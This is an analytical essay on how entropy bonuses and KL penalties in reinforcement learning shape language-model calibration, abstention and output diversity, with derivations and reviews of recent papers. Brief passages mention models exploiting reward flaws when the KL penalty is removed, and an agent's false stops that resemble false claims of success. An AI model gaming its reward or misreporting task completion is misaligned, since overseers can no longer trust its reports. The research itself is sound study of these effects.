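Dropout is unlikely to have affected the confidence of current large models much, since published training recipes for large open models rarely mention it. Developers of closed models could be using it, but the single-pass experiments suggest they have little reason to do so in pretraining.

Dropout could matter more for the many smaller models that people adapt with LoRA on limited data, where overfitting can cause overconfidence. The classifier results suggest that dropout may reduce it. An experiment could answer many of the open questions by fine-tuning a chat model at several dropout rates, testing each version with dropout switched off, and comparing the probabilities and hedging in their answers.

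## Does an entropy bonus keep a model uncertain about the right things?

Label smoothing, weight decay and dropout act mostly while a model learns from text, when cross-entropy already favours accurate probabilities. An entropy bonus acts during reinforcement learning, when the main objective does not favour them. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives no calibration signal. Developers add τ times the model's entropy, $H$, to this reward. The bonus keeps probabilities spread out, but it rewards spread whether or not the model has reason to be unsure.

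### The optimum

Take a set of questions that a model cannot tell apart, each with two possible answers, and suppose that A is right on a share $p$ of them and B on the rest. If the model answers A with probability $q$, its average reward plus the bonus is

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p) + \tau H(q)$$

Without the bonus, this is a straight line in $q$ with slope $2p-1$. If $p$ is 0.7, the best policy is to answer A every time. With the bonus, the slope becomes $(2p-1) - \tau \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is zero at

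$$q = \sigma\!\left(\frac{2p-1}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

For any number of responses, the same calculation gives each response $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)/\tau}$, where $r(y)$ is its average reward. This formula does not include the starting model, but it would with a KL penalty.

| Chance that A is right | Probability of A with τ = 0.472 | τ needed for calibration |
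|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.604 | 0.493 |
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.472 |
| 0.80 | 0.781 | 0.433 |
| 0.90 | 0.845 | 0.364 |
| 0.99 | 0.889 | 0.213 |

With τ = 0.472, the model is calibrated when $p$ is 0.7 but underconfident by 5.5 points when $p$ is 0.9, so no single τ suits both. The mismatch is small on hard questions and larger on easy ones. If A were always right, the model would still answer B 10.7% of the time. The τ needed for calibration also depends on the number of alternatives. If A is right 70% of the time and three other answers are right 10% of the time each, the model is calibrated at τ = 0.308 rather than 0.472.

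Varying the answer to reflect uncertainty also lowers accuracy. Suppose A is correct 70% of the time and B the other 30%. A model that always answers A is right 70% of the time, but one that answers A and B in those proportions is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). It would be better for the model to always answer A and say it is 70% sure, but an entropy bonus doesn't train it to do that.

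### Wordings and answers

The entropy of a model's responses is the entropy of its answers plus the average entropy of the wording given the answer. Suppose two models are asked for the capital of Australia. The first always answers Canberra but chooses evenly among four ways to phrase it. The second chooses evenly among four cities and has one phrasing for each. Both have an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39, and receive the same bonus, although only the second is uncertain about the capital.

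*Semantic entropy* distinguishes the two cases. An experimenter samples several responses, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. The result is 0 for the first model and 1.39 for the second.

A bonus on whole responses also favours answers with more wordings, because every wording of an answer is equally likely at the optimum. Suppose A is right 70% of the time but has only one acceptable wording, while B has three. With τ = 0.472, the model would answer A only 43.8% of the time, so it would give the worse answer more often.

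Researchers use much smaller coefficients for language models, often around 0.001. At τ = 0.001 and $p$ = 0.7, A would be $e^{400}$ times as likely as B, which leaves no measurable doubt about the answer. But two wordings of A earn the same reward, so even the weakest bonus makes them equally likely at the optimum. A bonus this small should therefore preserve variety in wording and reasoning much more than doubt between answers. Real training runs stop well short of the optimum, so some doubt between answers may remain too.

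### Bonuses on tokens

In practice, developers compute the bonus from the model's next-token distributions. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) averages entropy over the tokens of a response, and Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) use the same average in the bonus they study in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*.

The average entropy across tokens gives little weight to the choice of answer. In a 1,000-token solution where a single token decides between A and B, a 50/50 split at that token adds only 0.0007 to the average. Raising the entropy at each of the other tokens by 0.001 adds more, without changing how uncertain the model is about the answer.

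A large vocabulary causes another problem. Suppose one token out of 128,000 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn nothing. With τ = 0.472, the value that gave calibrated doubt between two answers, the optimal probability of the right token is 0.0065%. A bonus large enough to preserve that doubt would make the model write nonsense if it were applied to each token.

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, uses this difference in scale to explain why a technique that works in games and robotics has done little for language models. Williams and Peng introduced entropy bonuses in 1991, and they became common in tasks with far fewer possible actions. Shen bounds how far a model with a bonus can fall short of the best reward. Part of the bound is

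$$\tau\, T \ln\frac{|V|}{|Y^*|^{1/T}}$$

where $T$ is the maximum length of a response, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $|Y^*|$ is the number of optimal responses. With one optimal response of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, this part is about 11,760τ, so keeping it below 0.1 would require a τ under 0.00001. This is a worst case for a bonus that adds up entropy over tokens, and the actual loss may be much smaller. In an artificial task with 100,000 actions, a bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

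Jiang and colleagues saw the same problem in a real model. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coefficient of 0.005, its entropy exploded by step 40. On an example problem, the distribution for the first token was nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and the model wrote mostly meaningless text. A coefficient of 0.001 did not cause an explosion. A constant coefficient that works at first can also fail later. In one of Shen's runs, entropy was stable at first but swung widely after step 200.

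Both papers propose computing the bonus only over the model's more probable tokens, so that it no longer rewards nonsense. Jiang and colleagues also limit it to positions where entropy is already high, and pull entropy towards its initial level instead of the maximum. On five mathematics benchmarks, the average accuracy of single responses was 44.2% without a bonus, 44.5% with an ordinary one and 46.1% with theirs. Even with these changes, the bonus doesn't distinguish doubt about the answer from variety in plausible wording.

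### Does reward training have to collapse onto one response?

*Entropy collapse* is a sharp fall in a model's entropy during reinforcement learning that leaves nearly all the probability at each step on a few tokens. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the training objective makes this unavoidable. Their Proposition 4.1 states that, without entropy regularization, any optimal solution puts all its probability on a single correct response.

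The proposition is false as stated. If two responses are both correct, a model that always writes the first earns an average reward of 1, and so does a model that alternates between them. The proof relies on a theorem that at least one optimum lies at a corner of the set of possible distributions, where one response has all the probability, but the theorem doesn't imply that every optimum lies at a corner. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in the detailed proof in their appendix that any distribution over correct responses achieves the same reward.

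Maximizing the reward rules out giving probability to answers that are more often wrong. In the two-answer example, A gets a higher average reward than the other answer whenever $p$ is above 0.5, but every wording of A gets the same reward. Explaining why models also settle on a few wordings requires looking at how training proceeds.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer such an account. They simplify the model to one adjustable logit per outcome and follow the gradient of the average reward. The ratio between the probabilities of outcomes $i$ and $j$ then changes at the rate

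$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where the *advantage* $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the model's current average reward. Each outcome's probability multiplies its own update, so the more common of two equally good outcomes grows faster.

Suppose a model writes two correct responses with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong one with probability 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.2. The logit of the first rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and that of the second at 0.06. When the wrong response has fallen to 1%, the correct ones have probabilities of about 78% and 21%. The gap then widens more and more slowly, because the advantages shrink as the wrong response disappears.

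This result depends on the update rule. In its analysis, *CDE* (2025) uses a rule that multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales, so two equally rewarded responses would keep their original probability ratio. Its method adds a bonus for surprising responses, capped so that a wrong response never receives a positive reward. Among correct responses, the less probable ones therefore gain more.

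Sinha and colleagues also state that collapse is independent of entropy regularization. That holds only if the objective excludes the entropy bonus, because with the bonus included, the optimum gives equally rewarded responses equal probability. It is easier to defend their weaker claim that a bonus only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. In their test on a two-dimensional grid with several equally good targets, GRPO settled mostly on one target even with an entropy bonus.

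Their remedy is to divide each reward by how often the outcome occurs, which leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. In the two-answer example, A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3, so the model would answer A 70% of the time. It would also be calibrated at $p$ = 0.9, whereas no single entropy bonus can calibrate it at both 0.7 and 0.9. This follows from their formula, but they did not test it. They designed the method to find diverse solutions. It would lose as much accuracy as any policy that samples answers in proportion to their chance of being right.

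### What drives collapse in practice

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, by Jin, Gao and colleagues, traces entropy collapse to tokens with positive advantages, which are the tokens in better-than-average responses. A model mostly samples tokens to which it already assigns high probability. Rewarding these tokens makes them even more likely and other tokens less likely, while penalizing them does the reverse.

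In a test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average entropy of the model's responses was 0.366 before training. Ordinary GRPO with four updates per batch reduced it to 0.018. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages reduced it to 0.015, while training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages raised it to 0.884.

Other settings also affected entropy, which ended at 0.118 with one update per batch instead of four. GRPO also limits how much a token's probability can rise before the model stops learning from that token in the current batch. With the usual limit of 20%, a token at 1% can reach only about 1.2%, so rare tokens can gain less probability in absolute terms than common ones. With the limit raised to 28%, entropy ended at 0.539. Final entropy can therefore differ thirtyfold between recipes without an entropy bonus.

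Higher entropy did not necessarily reduce accuracy, so task scores are a poor guide to confidence, as they are in translation. A model trained with an adaptive bonus that kept entropy near its original level averaged 45.4% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO.

### Measured confidence

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and no KL penalty. They report that average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and that overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This error counts only groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy. The text attributes both results to one competition, AIME 2024, but the error figures match the averages over five benchmarks in their main table:

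| Before → after GRPO | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence from token probabilities | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.426 → 0.363 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

ECE improved for both token probabilities and stated confidence, as it did in Xie and colleagues' experiment, probably because accuracy rose. Discrimination worsened for both, and stated confidence ended up little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Overconfidence error rose for token probabilities but fell for stated confidence, so whether GRPO makes models more overconfident depends on which measure is used.

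Ma and colleagues also report an overconfidence error of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248, although by the published formula this error is one part of ECE and cannot exceed it. They may have averaged only over the overconfident groups, in which case the error would measure how overconfident those groups were but not how many answers they contained.

The paper also defines confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a response, which is hard to reconcile with its results. For a 1,000-token solution, a product of 0.88 would require an average token probability of about 99.99%, so the reported figures are probably averages over tokens instead. If so, the rise from 0.88 to 0.98 largely reflects greater certainty about wording. The main comparison includes no entropy bonus, so it cannot show whether one would have helped.

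Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with entropy bonus coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, where the negative value rewards low entropy. They then compared the average log-probability per token in right and wrong responses. Ordinary GRPO raised the average for both and narrowed the gap between them. The negative coefficient strengthened both changes, while the positive ones weakened them, 0.002 more than 0.001.

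This is the most direct evidence that an entropy bonus limits overconfidence, but it is incomplete. The researchers plotted the distributions but did not report ECE or AUROC. They call the narrower gap miscalibration, although it has more to do with discrimination. They also measured the probability of whole responses, which depends heavily on wording. The variety of word sequences in the responses closely followed entropy during training, with a rank correlation of 0.88, so part of what the bonus preserved was variety in wording. With a coefficient of 0.002, entropy kept rising late in training, and nothing in the method would stop it at the level that matches the model's accuracy.

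GRPO had a similar effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the probabilities of all responses and narrowing the gap between right and wrong ones. The researchers expected training only on tokens without positive advantages to lower confidence, but it raised confidence in both right and wrong responses. Entropy collapse therefore doesn't account for all of the rise in confidence.

### "However" and other high-entropy tokens

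Entropy varies within a response. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured entropy in mathematical solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. Words that connect or direct the reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however", had higher average entropy than other tokens. Sentences in which the model checked its work, which they identified by words such as "verify", also had higher average entropy. Jiang and colleagues likewise found high entropy at words such as "Once" and "Then".

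An entropy bonus wouldn't necessarily make a model reconsider more often. The bonus makes the probabilities of the possible next words more even, so if "however" has a probability of 5% and "therefore" has 95%, it favours "however", and it favours "therefore" if the probabilities are reversed. High entropy at "however" means only that the model was unsure what to write at that point, not that it doubted its answer.

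Cheng and colleagues encourage these tokens with a different method that is easy to confuse with an entropy bonus. They increase each token's advantage by an amount that grows with its entropy, but treat that amount as a constant, so training doesn't directly reward higher entropy. When a high-entropy token appears in a good response, the model learns it more strongly and becomes more certain at that point. Cheng and colleagues report longer responses, more self-checking and less uncertainty at these tokens. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, entropy under this method ended at 0.017, slightly lower than under ordinary GRPO.

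### Lowering entropy on purpose

Some researchers reduce entropy deliberately. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model only for low entropy, without checking its answers against correct ones, and reports better results on mathematics and science benchmarks. The two-answer example shows how this can work. A calibrated model that answers A 70% of the time is right on 58% of questions, and sharpening it until it always answers A raises this to 70%. The model has learned nothing new about the questions, and its confidence in A is now 30 points too high. The paper warns that the method can fail catastrophically when a model is confidently wrong.

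Sharpening may sometimes improve calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models tend to be underconfident when they reason step by step, so reducing entropy somewhat could bring their confidence in their answers closer to their accuracy. But training that rewards only low entropy would still reward further reductions after confidence matched accuracy.

*Entropy Regularization* (Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) lowers entropy during SFT, for tasks that have several correct solutions but only one in the training data. Suppose answers 1 and 2 are always right, answer 3 is always wrong, and each training question comes with one of the right answers, chosen at random. An ideal model would give the three answers probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. A model that memorised the examples might give 5/8 to the answer shown, 1/8 to the other right answer and 1/4 to the wrong one.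 The memorising model has a lower cross-entropy loss on the training data, 0.47 against 0.69. But its entropy is higher, 0.90 against 0.69, so adding an entropy penalty with a weight above about 1.08 gives the ideal model the lower total loss.

They report that consistently more solutions in mathematics and coding pass an automatic check. They also describe work by Agarwal and colleagues (2025), who improved performance by minimizing entropy on a model's own unlabelled outputs. Both methods reward low entropy, which is what the confidence penalty that Pereyra and colleagues added to supervised training penalizes.

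An entropy bonus and an entropy penalty suit different kinds of uncertainty, which can't be distinguished by entropy alone. If several answers are right, a model can stop giving some of them without being wrong more often. If only one is right and the model can't tell which, an entropy penalty makes it overconfident. For example, when A is right 70% of the time, adding half the entropy to the cross-entropy loss raises the probability of A that minimizes the loss from 70% to 81.2%.

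### Hedging and abstention

Experiments that vary an entropy bonus and then count hedges or abstentions appear to be missing from the literature. The formula for the optimum suggests that a bonus would produce abstentions at poorly chosen moments. Add a third response, "I don't know", to the two-answer example and give it a reward of 0. With τ = 0.472, the probabilities are:

| Chance that A is right | A | B | "I don't know" |
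|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.6% | 42.6% | 14.8% |
| 0.7 | 60.4% | 25.9% | 13.7% |
| 0.9 | 75.1% | 13.8% | 11.2% |

The model would abstain nearly as often with good evidence as with none, because the bonus keeps some probability on abstention in both cases. With a coefficient of 0.001, it would almost never abstain at the optimum. No one seems to have tested either prediction on a language model.

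A more direct approach is to reward a model for writing out several possibilities. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-8B model to list three possible diagnoses in one response, with a reward for each correct one. By their measure, the model gave an average of 0.79 correct diagnoses per case, compared with 0.62 for three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer. However, its first diagnosis was less accurate, at 42% compared with 50%. One version of the method also trains the model to give a confidence level for each answer.

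Entropy can also help as a measurement instead of a bonus. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to report an uncertainty derived from entropy, which reduces ECE from 42.0% to 7.2% on factual questions. The method rewards the model only for reporting this uncertainty accurately, not for having higher entropy.

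## Does a KL penalty preserve calibration?

A KL penalty seems safer for calibration than an entropy bonus. An entropy bonus pulls a model towards giving every response the same probability, while a KL penalty pulls it towards the reference model, which may already be well calibrated. But the KL penalty only slows the move towards overconfidence, and it preserves the reference model's errors along with its accurate probabilities.

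### The optimum

With a KL penalty, training looks for the model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the solution:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

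The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the result. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the negative KL divergence equals the model's entropy plus the average of $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the model's responses. The penalty is therefore an entropy bonus combined with a reward for responses that are probable under the reference model.

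In the earlier two-answer example, A was right on 70% of the questions and B on the rest. Suppose the reference model is calibrated and gives A 70%. At the optimum, the odds of A are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\, e^{0.4/\beta}$$

With β = 1 the model gives A 77.7%, and with β = 0.1 it gives A 99.2%. With β = 0.01, B's probability is about $2 \times 10^{-18}$. The exponent is positive for every finite β, so the model always ends up more than 70% sure of A. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. But that probability can be so small, as B's is with β = 0.01, that no one would ever sample the answer.

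Overconfidence also adds little to the KL divergence. Moving from 70% to complete certainty adds only −ln 0.7, or 0.36. This matters when developers set a target for the divergence and let β adjust, as the first work on RLHF for language models did. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, a controller raised β by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below. If the target for a whole response were 5, becoming certain of A would use only 7% of it, leaving the rest for changes in style.

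### The reference model's errors

The reference model may not be calibrated. The next table shows the optimal confidence in A for four reference models, when A is right on 70% of the questions in every case:

| Reference model's confidence in A | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.6% | 27.2% | 93.2% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 70% | 70.8% | 77.7% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 93.1% | 99.8% |

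If the reference model is overconfident, a strong penalty keeps the trained model overconfident. If the reference model favours the wrong answer, as in the first row, a strong penalty leaves the trained model wrong most of the time. A model that starts out giving A less than 70% can become calibrated during training, but only at one value of β. That value is about 0.18 for the model that starts at 20% and 0.472 for the one that starts at 50%. The second value is the same as for the entropy bonus, because the KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus when the reference model gives both answers equal probability. Base models tend to be underconfident when they reason step by step, so a moderate penalty could leave some of them better calibrated than they started.

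Developers often use an SFT model as the reference, and SFT can cause overconfidence. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning damaged calibration significantly but that RLHF afterwards had little effect on it. A strong penalty would produce this result by keeping the model close to an already miscalibrated reference, but so would a short or gentle RLHF run.

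*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports a different pattern, in which an RLHF model looked very miscalibrated but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. The formula may explain why one temperature could be enough. With a calibrated reference model and β = 1/3, the optimal confidence is 73%, 89% and 99% when A is right 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. A temperature of 2.5 lowers these to 60%, 69% and 86%, close to the true rates. The match is only suggestive, because β = 1/3 is the value that fits best and RLHF rewards what people prefer rather than what is correct.

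The repair works in this example because the optimum keeps questions in the same order of confidence. With a much weaker penalty, the order still holds mathematically, but the differences in confidence are too small to detect in practice. At β = 0.01, 50 sampled answers would all be A, whether A was right on 60% of the questions or on 90%.

### Weak penalties and equal rewards

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a loss of diversity is often what the objective specifies, so a better optimizer would not prevent it. Their argument compares two responses at the optimum:

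$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

A weak penalty makes the last term very large. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of only 0.01 between two responses multiplies the reference model's odds in favor of the higher-reward one by about 22,000.

When the two responses earn equal rewards, as is common in RLVR, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. Suppose the reference model uses one correct method 30% of the time and another correct method 1% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. As β falls, the probability of a wrong response approaches zero and the two methods' shares approach 96.8% and 3.2%, so weakening the penalty cannot raise the rarer method above 3.2%.

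This is compatible with the account by Sinha and colleagues, in which the KL penalty, like the entropy bonus, only opposes the pressure to collapse. The ratio stays at 30 to 1 at the optimum, but if the penalty is weak, that pressure can push the ratio well past 30 to 1 during training.

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose is to change the reward. Among the good responses to a prompt, their method picks one with a high reference probability as an anchor. It then raises the reward of the other good responses by just enough to make them all equally likely at the optimum. By the formula above, when the original rewards are equal, the increase is

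$$\beta \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{anchor})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

For the rarer method and β = 0.1, this is 0.1 × ln 30, or 0.34. At β = 0.001, it is 0.0034. They report greater diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

This method would not make a model better calibrated about which of two answers is right, because it evens out probabilities among responses that earn a high reward. On a question where A is right, B gets no reward, so the method does not raise its probability and the pressure towards certainty in the two-answer example remains.

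### Forward and reverse KL

The penalty discussed so far is the *reverse* KL divergence, $D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the responses of the model being trained. The *forward* divergence, $D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the reference model's responses. A common rule of thumb is that minimising the reverse divergence makes a model concentrate on one peak of the target distribution, while minimising the forward divergence makes it cover every peak.

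GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this rule does not carry over to a penalty added to a reward, because changing the direction changes which distribution is optimal. Tang and Munos give the optimum for the forward penalty:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the two-answer example, with a calibrated reference model, the two penalties give these probabilities for A:

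| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| 1 | 77.7% | 77.1% |
| 0.1 | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 99.3% |

When the penalty is weak, forward KL leaves the model less confident than reverse KL does, because the probability of B shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. But the model is still overconfident at every finite β. Reducing β from 1 to 0.1 raises confidence by 17 to 22 points, while changing the direction of the KL changes it by at most about 6 points in the table. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise conclude, in the October 2025 version of their paper, that diversity depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities. Forward KL also doesn't help the rarer of two equally rewarded methods, because their probabilities have the same denominator and so their ratio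 stays at 30 to 1.

### The gradient that the code follows

The number of possible responses is far too large to compute the KL divergence exactly, so developers estimate it from sampled responses. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, the two most common estimators are

$$\text{K1} = -\ln u, \qquad \text{K3} = u - 1 - \ln u$$

Suppose the model now gives A 90% and the reference model gives it 70%. K1 is 0.251 for a response that answers A and −1.099 for one that answers B. K3 is 0.029 for A and 0.901 for B. Both average 0.116, the correct divergence, when weighted by how often the model gives each answer. Many developers prefer K3 because it usually varies less from sample to sample.

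An estimator with the correct average can still give the wrong gradient. When code differentiates the estimate directly as part of the loss, it ignores the fact that changing the model also changes which responses it samples. Subtracting the estimate from the reward has the opposite gap: it accounts for the change in sampling but not for the change in the estimate itself. For the two-answer example, the average pull on A's logit back towards the reference model is:

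| Estimator and position | Average pull |
|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | 0.121 |
| K1 in the reward | 0.121 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.200 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.079 |

K1 in the loss only adds noise to the gradient. K3 in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign here, so it makes the model even more confident in A. Tang and Munos show that K3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, gives the gradient of the forward divergence. For responses of many tokens, however, they find that it does not match the gradient of any divergence between whole responses. The forward divergence averages over responses sampled from the reference model, but the training code samples them from the model being trained.

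In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested all four options by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, with β from 0.05 to 1. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β, and K1 in the loss was often unstable. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but K1 in the reward gave higher accuracy. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the relative improvement averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on physics, chemistry and biology questions. They did not measure calibration, but their results show that two runs with the same β can have very different penalties.

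The estimator also affects how often the KL penalty pulls the model toward the reference, and how strongly. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes GRPO's gradient and finds that the KL term acts mainly as a floor, raising probabilities that have fallen far below the reference. In the two-answer example, once the model is 99% sure of A, about 99% of the average pull comes from responses that answer B. A group of eight samples has a 92% chance of containing no such response, so the correction comes in rare, large updates. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, its average token confidence approached 100% on both right and wrong responses.

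### Does the penalty protect variety or reduce it?

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame reverse KL for a loss of variety in RLVR and recommend forward KL. In their experiments, models trained with a reverse KL penalty or with none could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. Their method applies forward KL only to training questions that the reference model almost always answers correctly, and uses no penalty on harder ones. On mathematics and database queries, it improved both the accuracy of single attempts and the chance that at least one of several attempts was right.

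These results do not isolate the effect of the KL divergence's direction, because the method also changes which questions the penalty applies to. The forward term, as the method computes it, amounts to continued supervised training on the reference model's correct responses, which could explain much of the benefit. The label "reverse KL" is also uncertain in this literature, because a GRPO baseline with the K3 estimator in its loss already follows a gradient closer to that of forward KL.

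*Beyond Mode Collapse* also recommends forward KL, but uses it to train the model to match a target distribution built from a group of sampled responses. The divergence therefore measures the model's distance from that target rather than from the reference model.

The trade-off between variety and accuracy is clearer in a small model. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a network of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs but eventually gave only one path for each pair, even over 100 samples. With a penalty, it kept many correct paths but had lower training accuracy. Stronger penalties preserved more variety and lowered training accuracy further.

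The paper's theorem for this setting has the same form as the general optimum: the probability of a step depends on its probability in the starting model and the chance that it leads to a valid path. A penalty therefore helps when the starting model is already capable and hinders when that model rarely takes a valid step, as a strong penalty did in the earlier example where the reference model gave the better answer a probability of only 20%. The experiment measures variety among correct paths, so it doesn't show whether a model keeps an accurate degree of doubt.

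Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, argue that the KL penalty can concentrate learning on ways of reasoning that already dominate, but that removing it can lead a model to exploit flaws in the reward. Their method keeps the penalty but reshapes the reference distribution, using signals such as the model's uncertainty during reasoning. *The Choice of Divergence* goes further, arguing that reverse KL speeds up this narrowing.

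Whether the penalty adds to entropy collapse depends on what would happen without it. In the example of the two correct methods, the penalty favours a ratio of 30 to 1. If training without a penalty would eliminate the rarer method, the penalty preserves variety. If better exploration would make both methods equally common, the penalty reduces variety by pulling them back to 30 to 1. In both cases, the optimum is no more concentrated than it would be under a weaker penalty of the same kind in the two-answer example.

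### What developers lose by dropping it

Most recent recipes for training on reasoning have dropped the KL penalty. Zhou and colleagues removed it from their method to save computation and encourage exploration. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, left it out of their GRPO runs because earlier work had found that it hindered optimization. Shah and colleagues found that smaller values of β gave higher accuracy in ordinary training. However, in asynchronous training, where a model learns from responses written by an older copy of itself, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss prevented instability that appeared without a penalty.

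Removing a very weak KL penalty probably has little effect on calibration. At β = 0.001, the reverse KL optimum leaves no measurable doubt about the answer, as with an entropy coefficient of the same size. Even the forward KL formula gives B less than 0.1%. But when several methods earn the same reward, even a tiny β fixes the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum. Dropping the penalty may therefore reduce variety in wording and reasoning more than it reduces doubt about the answer.

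### Experiments that vary β

Researchers who vary β usually measure reward or accuracy, but *Where to Look* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a measure that comes close to self-assessment. In its experiment, a model in a simulated home received a picture taken from some point inside. The model had to move until its view matched the picture exactly and then choose "Stop", which the instructions defined as declaring that it had reached the target. The *false-stop rate* is the share of these declarations that the model made in the wrong position.

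They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on expert routes with written reasoning, then trained it further with GRPO at two values of β. The counts of stops are approximate and follow from the published rates over 500 attempts:

| | Success rate | False-stop rate | False stops / all stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 24.8% | 2.4% | 3 / 127 |
| GRPO, β = 0.05 | 15.0% | 10.9% | 9 / 84 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 9.4% | 23.5% | 14 / 61 |

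The false-stop rate rose as the penalty weakened, as one would expect if the penalty preserved the reference model's good behaviour. But the numbers are small, and much of the rise came from a drop in correct stops from 124 to 47. The model had become worse at the whole task, including judging when it was finished. The experiment used only one model, included no run without the penalty (β = 0), and did not measure the model's confidence. A false stop resembles a false claim of success, so the result is more about behaviour than calibration.

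The reward probably matters more than β here. This version of GRPO trained on single steps and rewarded the model for matching the expert's action, so stopping too early scored the same as any other wrong move. Another version trained on whole attempts and subtracted 0.5 for a false stop. With β = 0.01, it made no false stops and succeeded in 51.4% of attempts. The two versions are not directly comparable, because the second started from a better model that already made no false stops and could see its earlier views. But training on whole attempts also eliminated false stops when it started from an untrained model whose few stops had all been wrong, so the accurate stopping in that case cannot have come from the reference model.

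Wang, Lou and colleagues measured confidence more directly, in GRPO runs on mathematics without a KL penalty. As the models became more accurate, they became worse at giving right responses a higher average token probability than wrong ones. The researchers argue that GRPO's gradient favors widening the gap between right and wrong responses even when the model already ranks them correctly, so it gives too little weight to pairs in the wrong order. The experiment had no penalized run for comparison, so it can't show whether a KL penalty would have reduced the damage.

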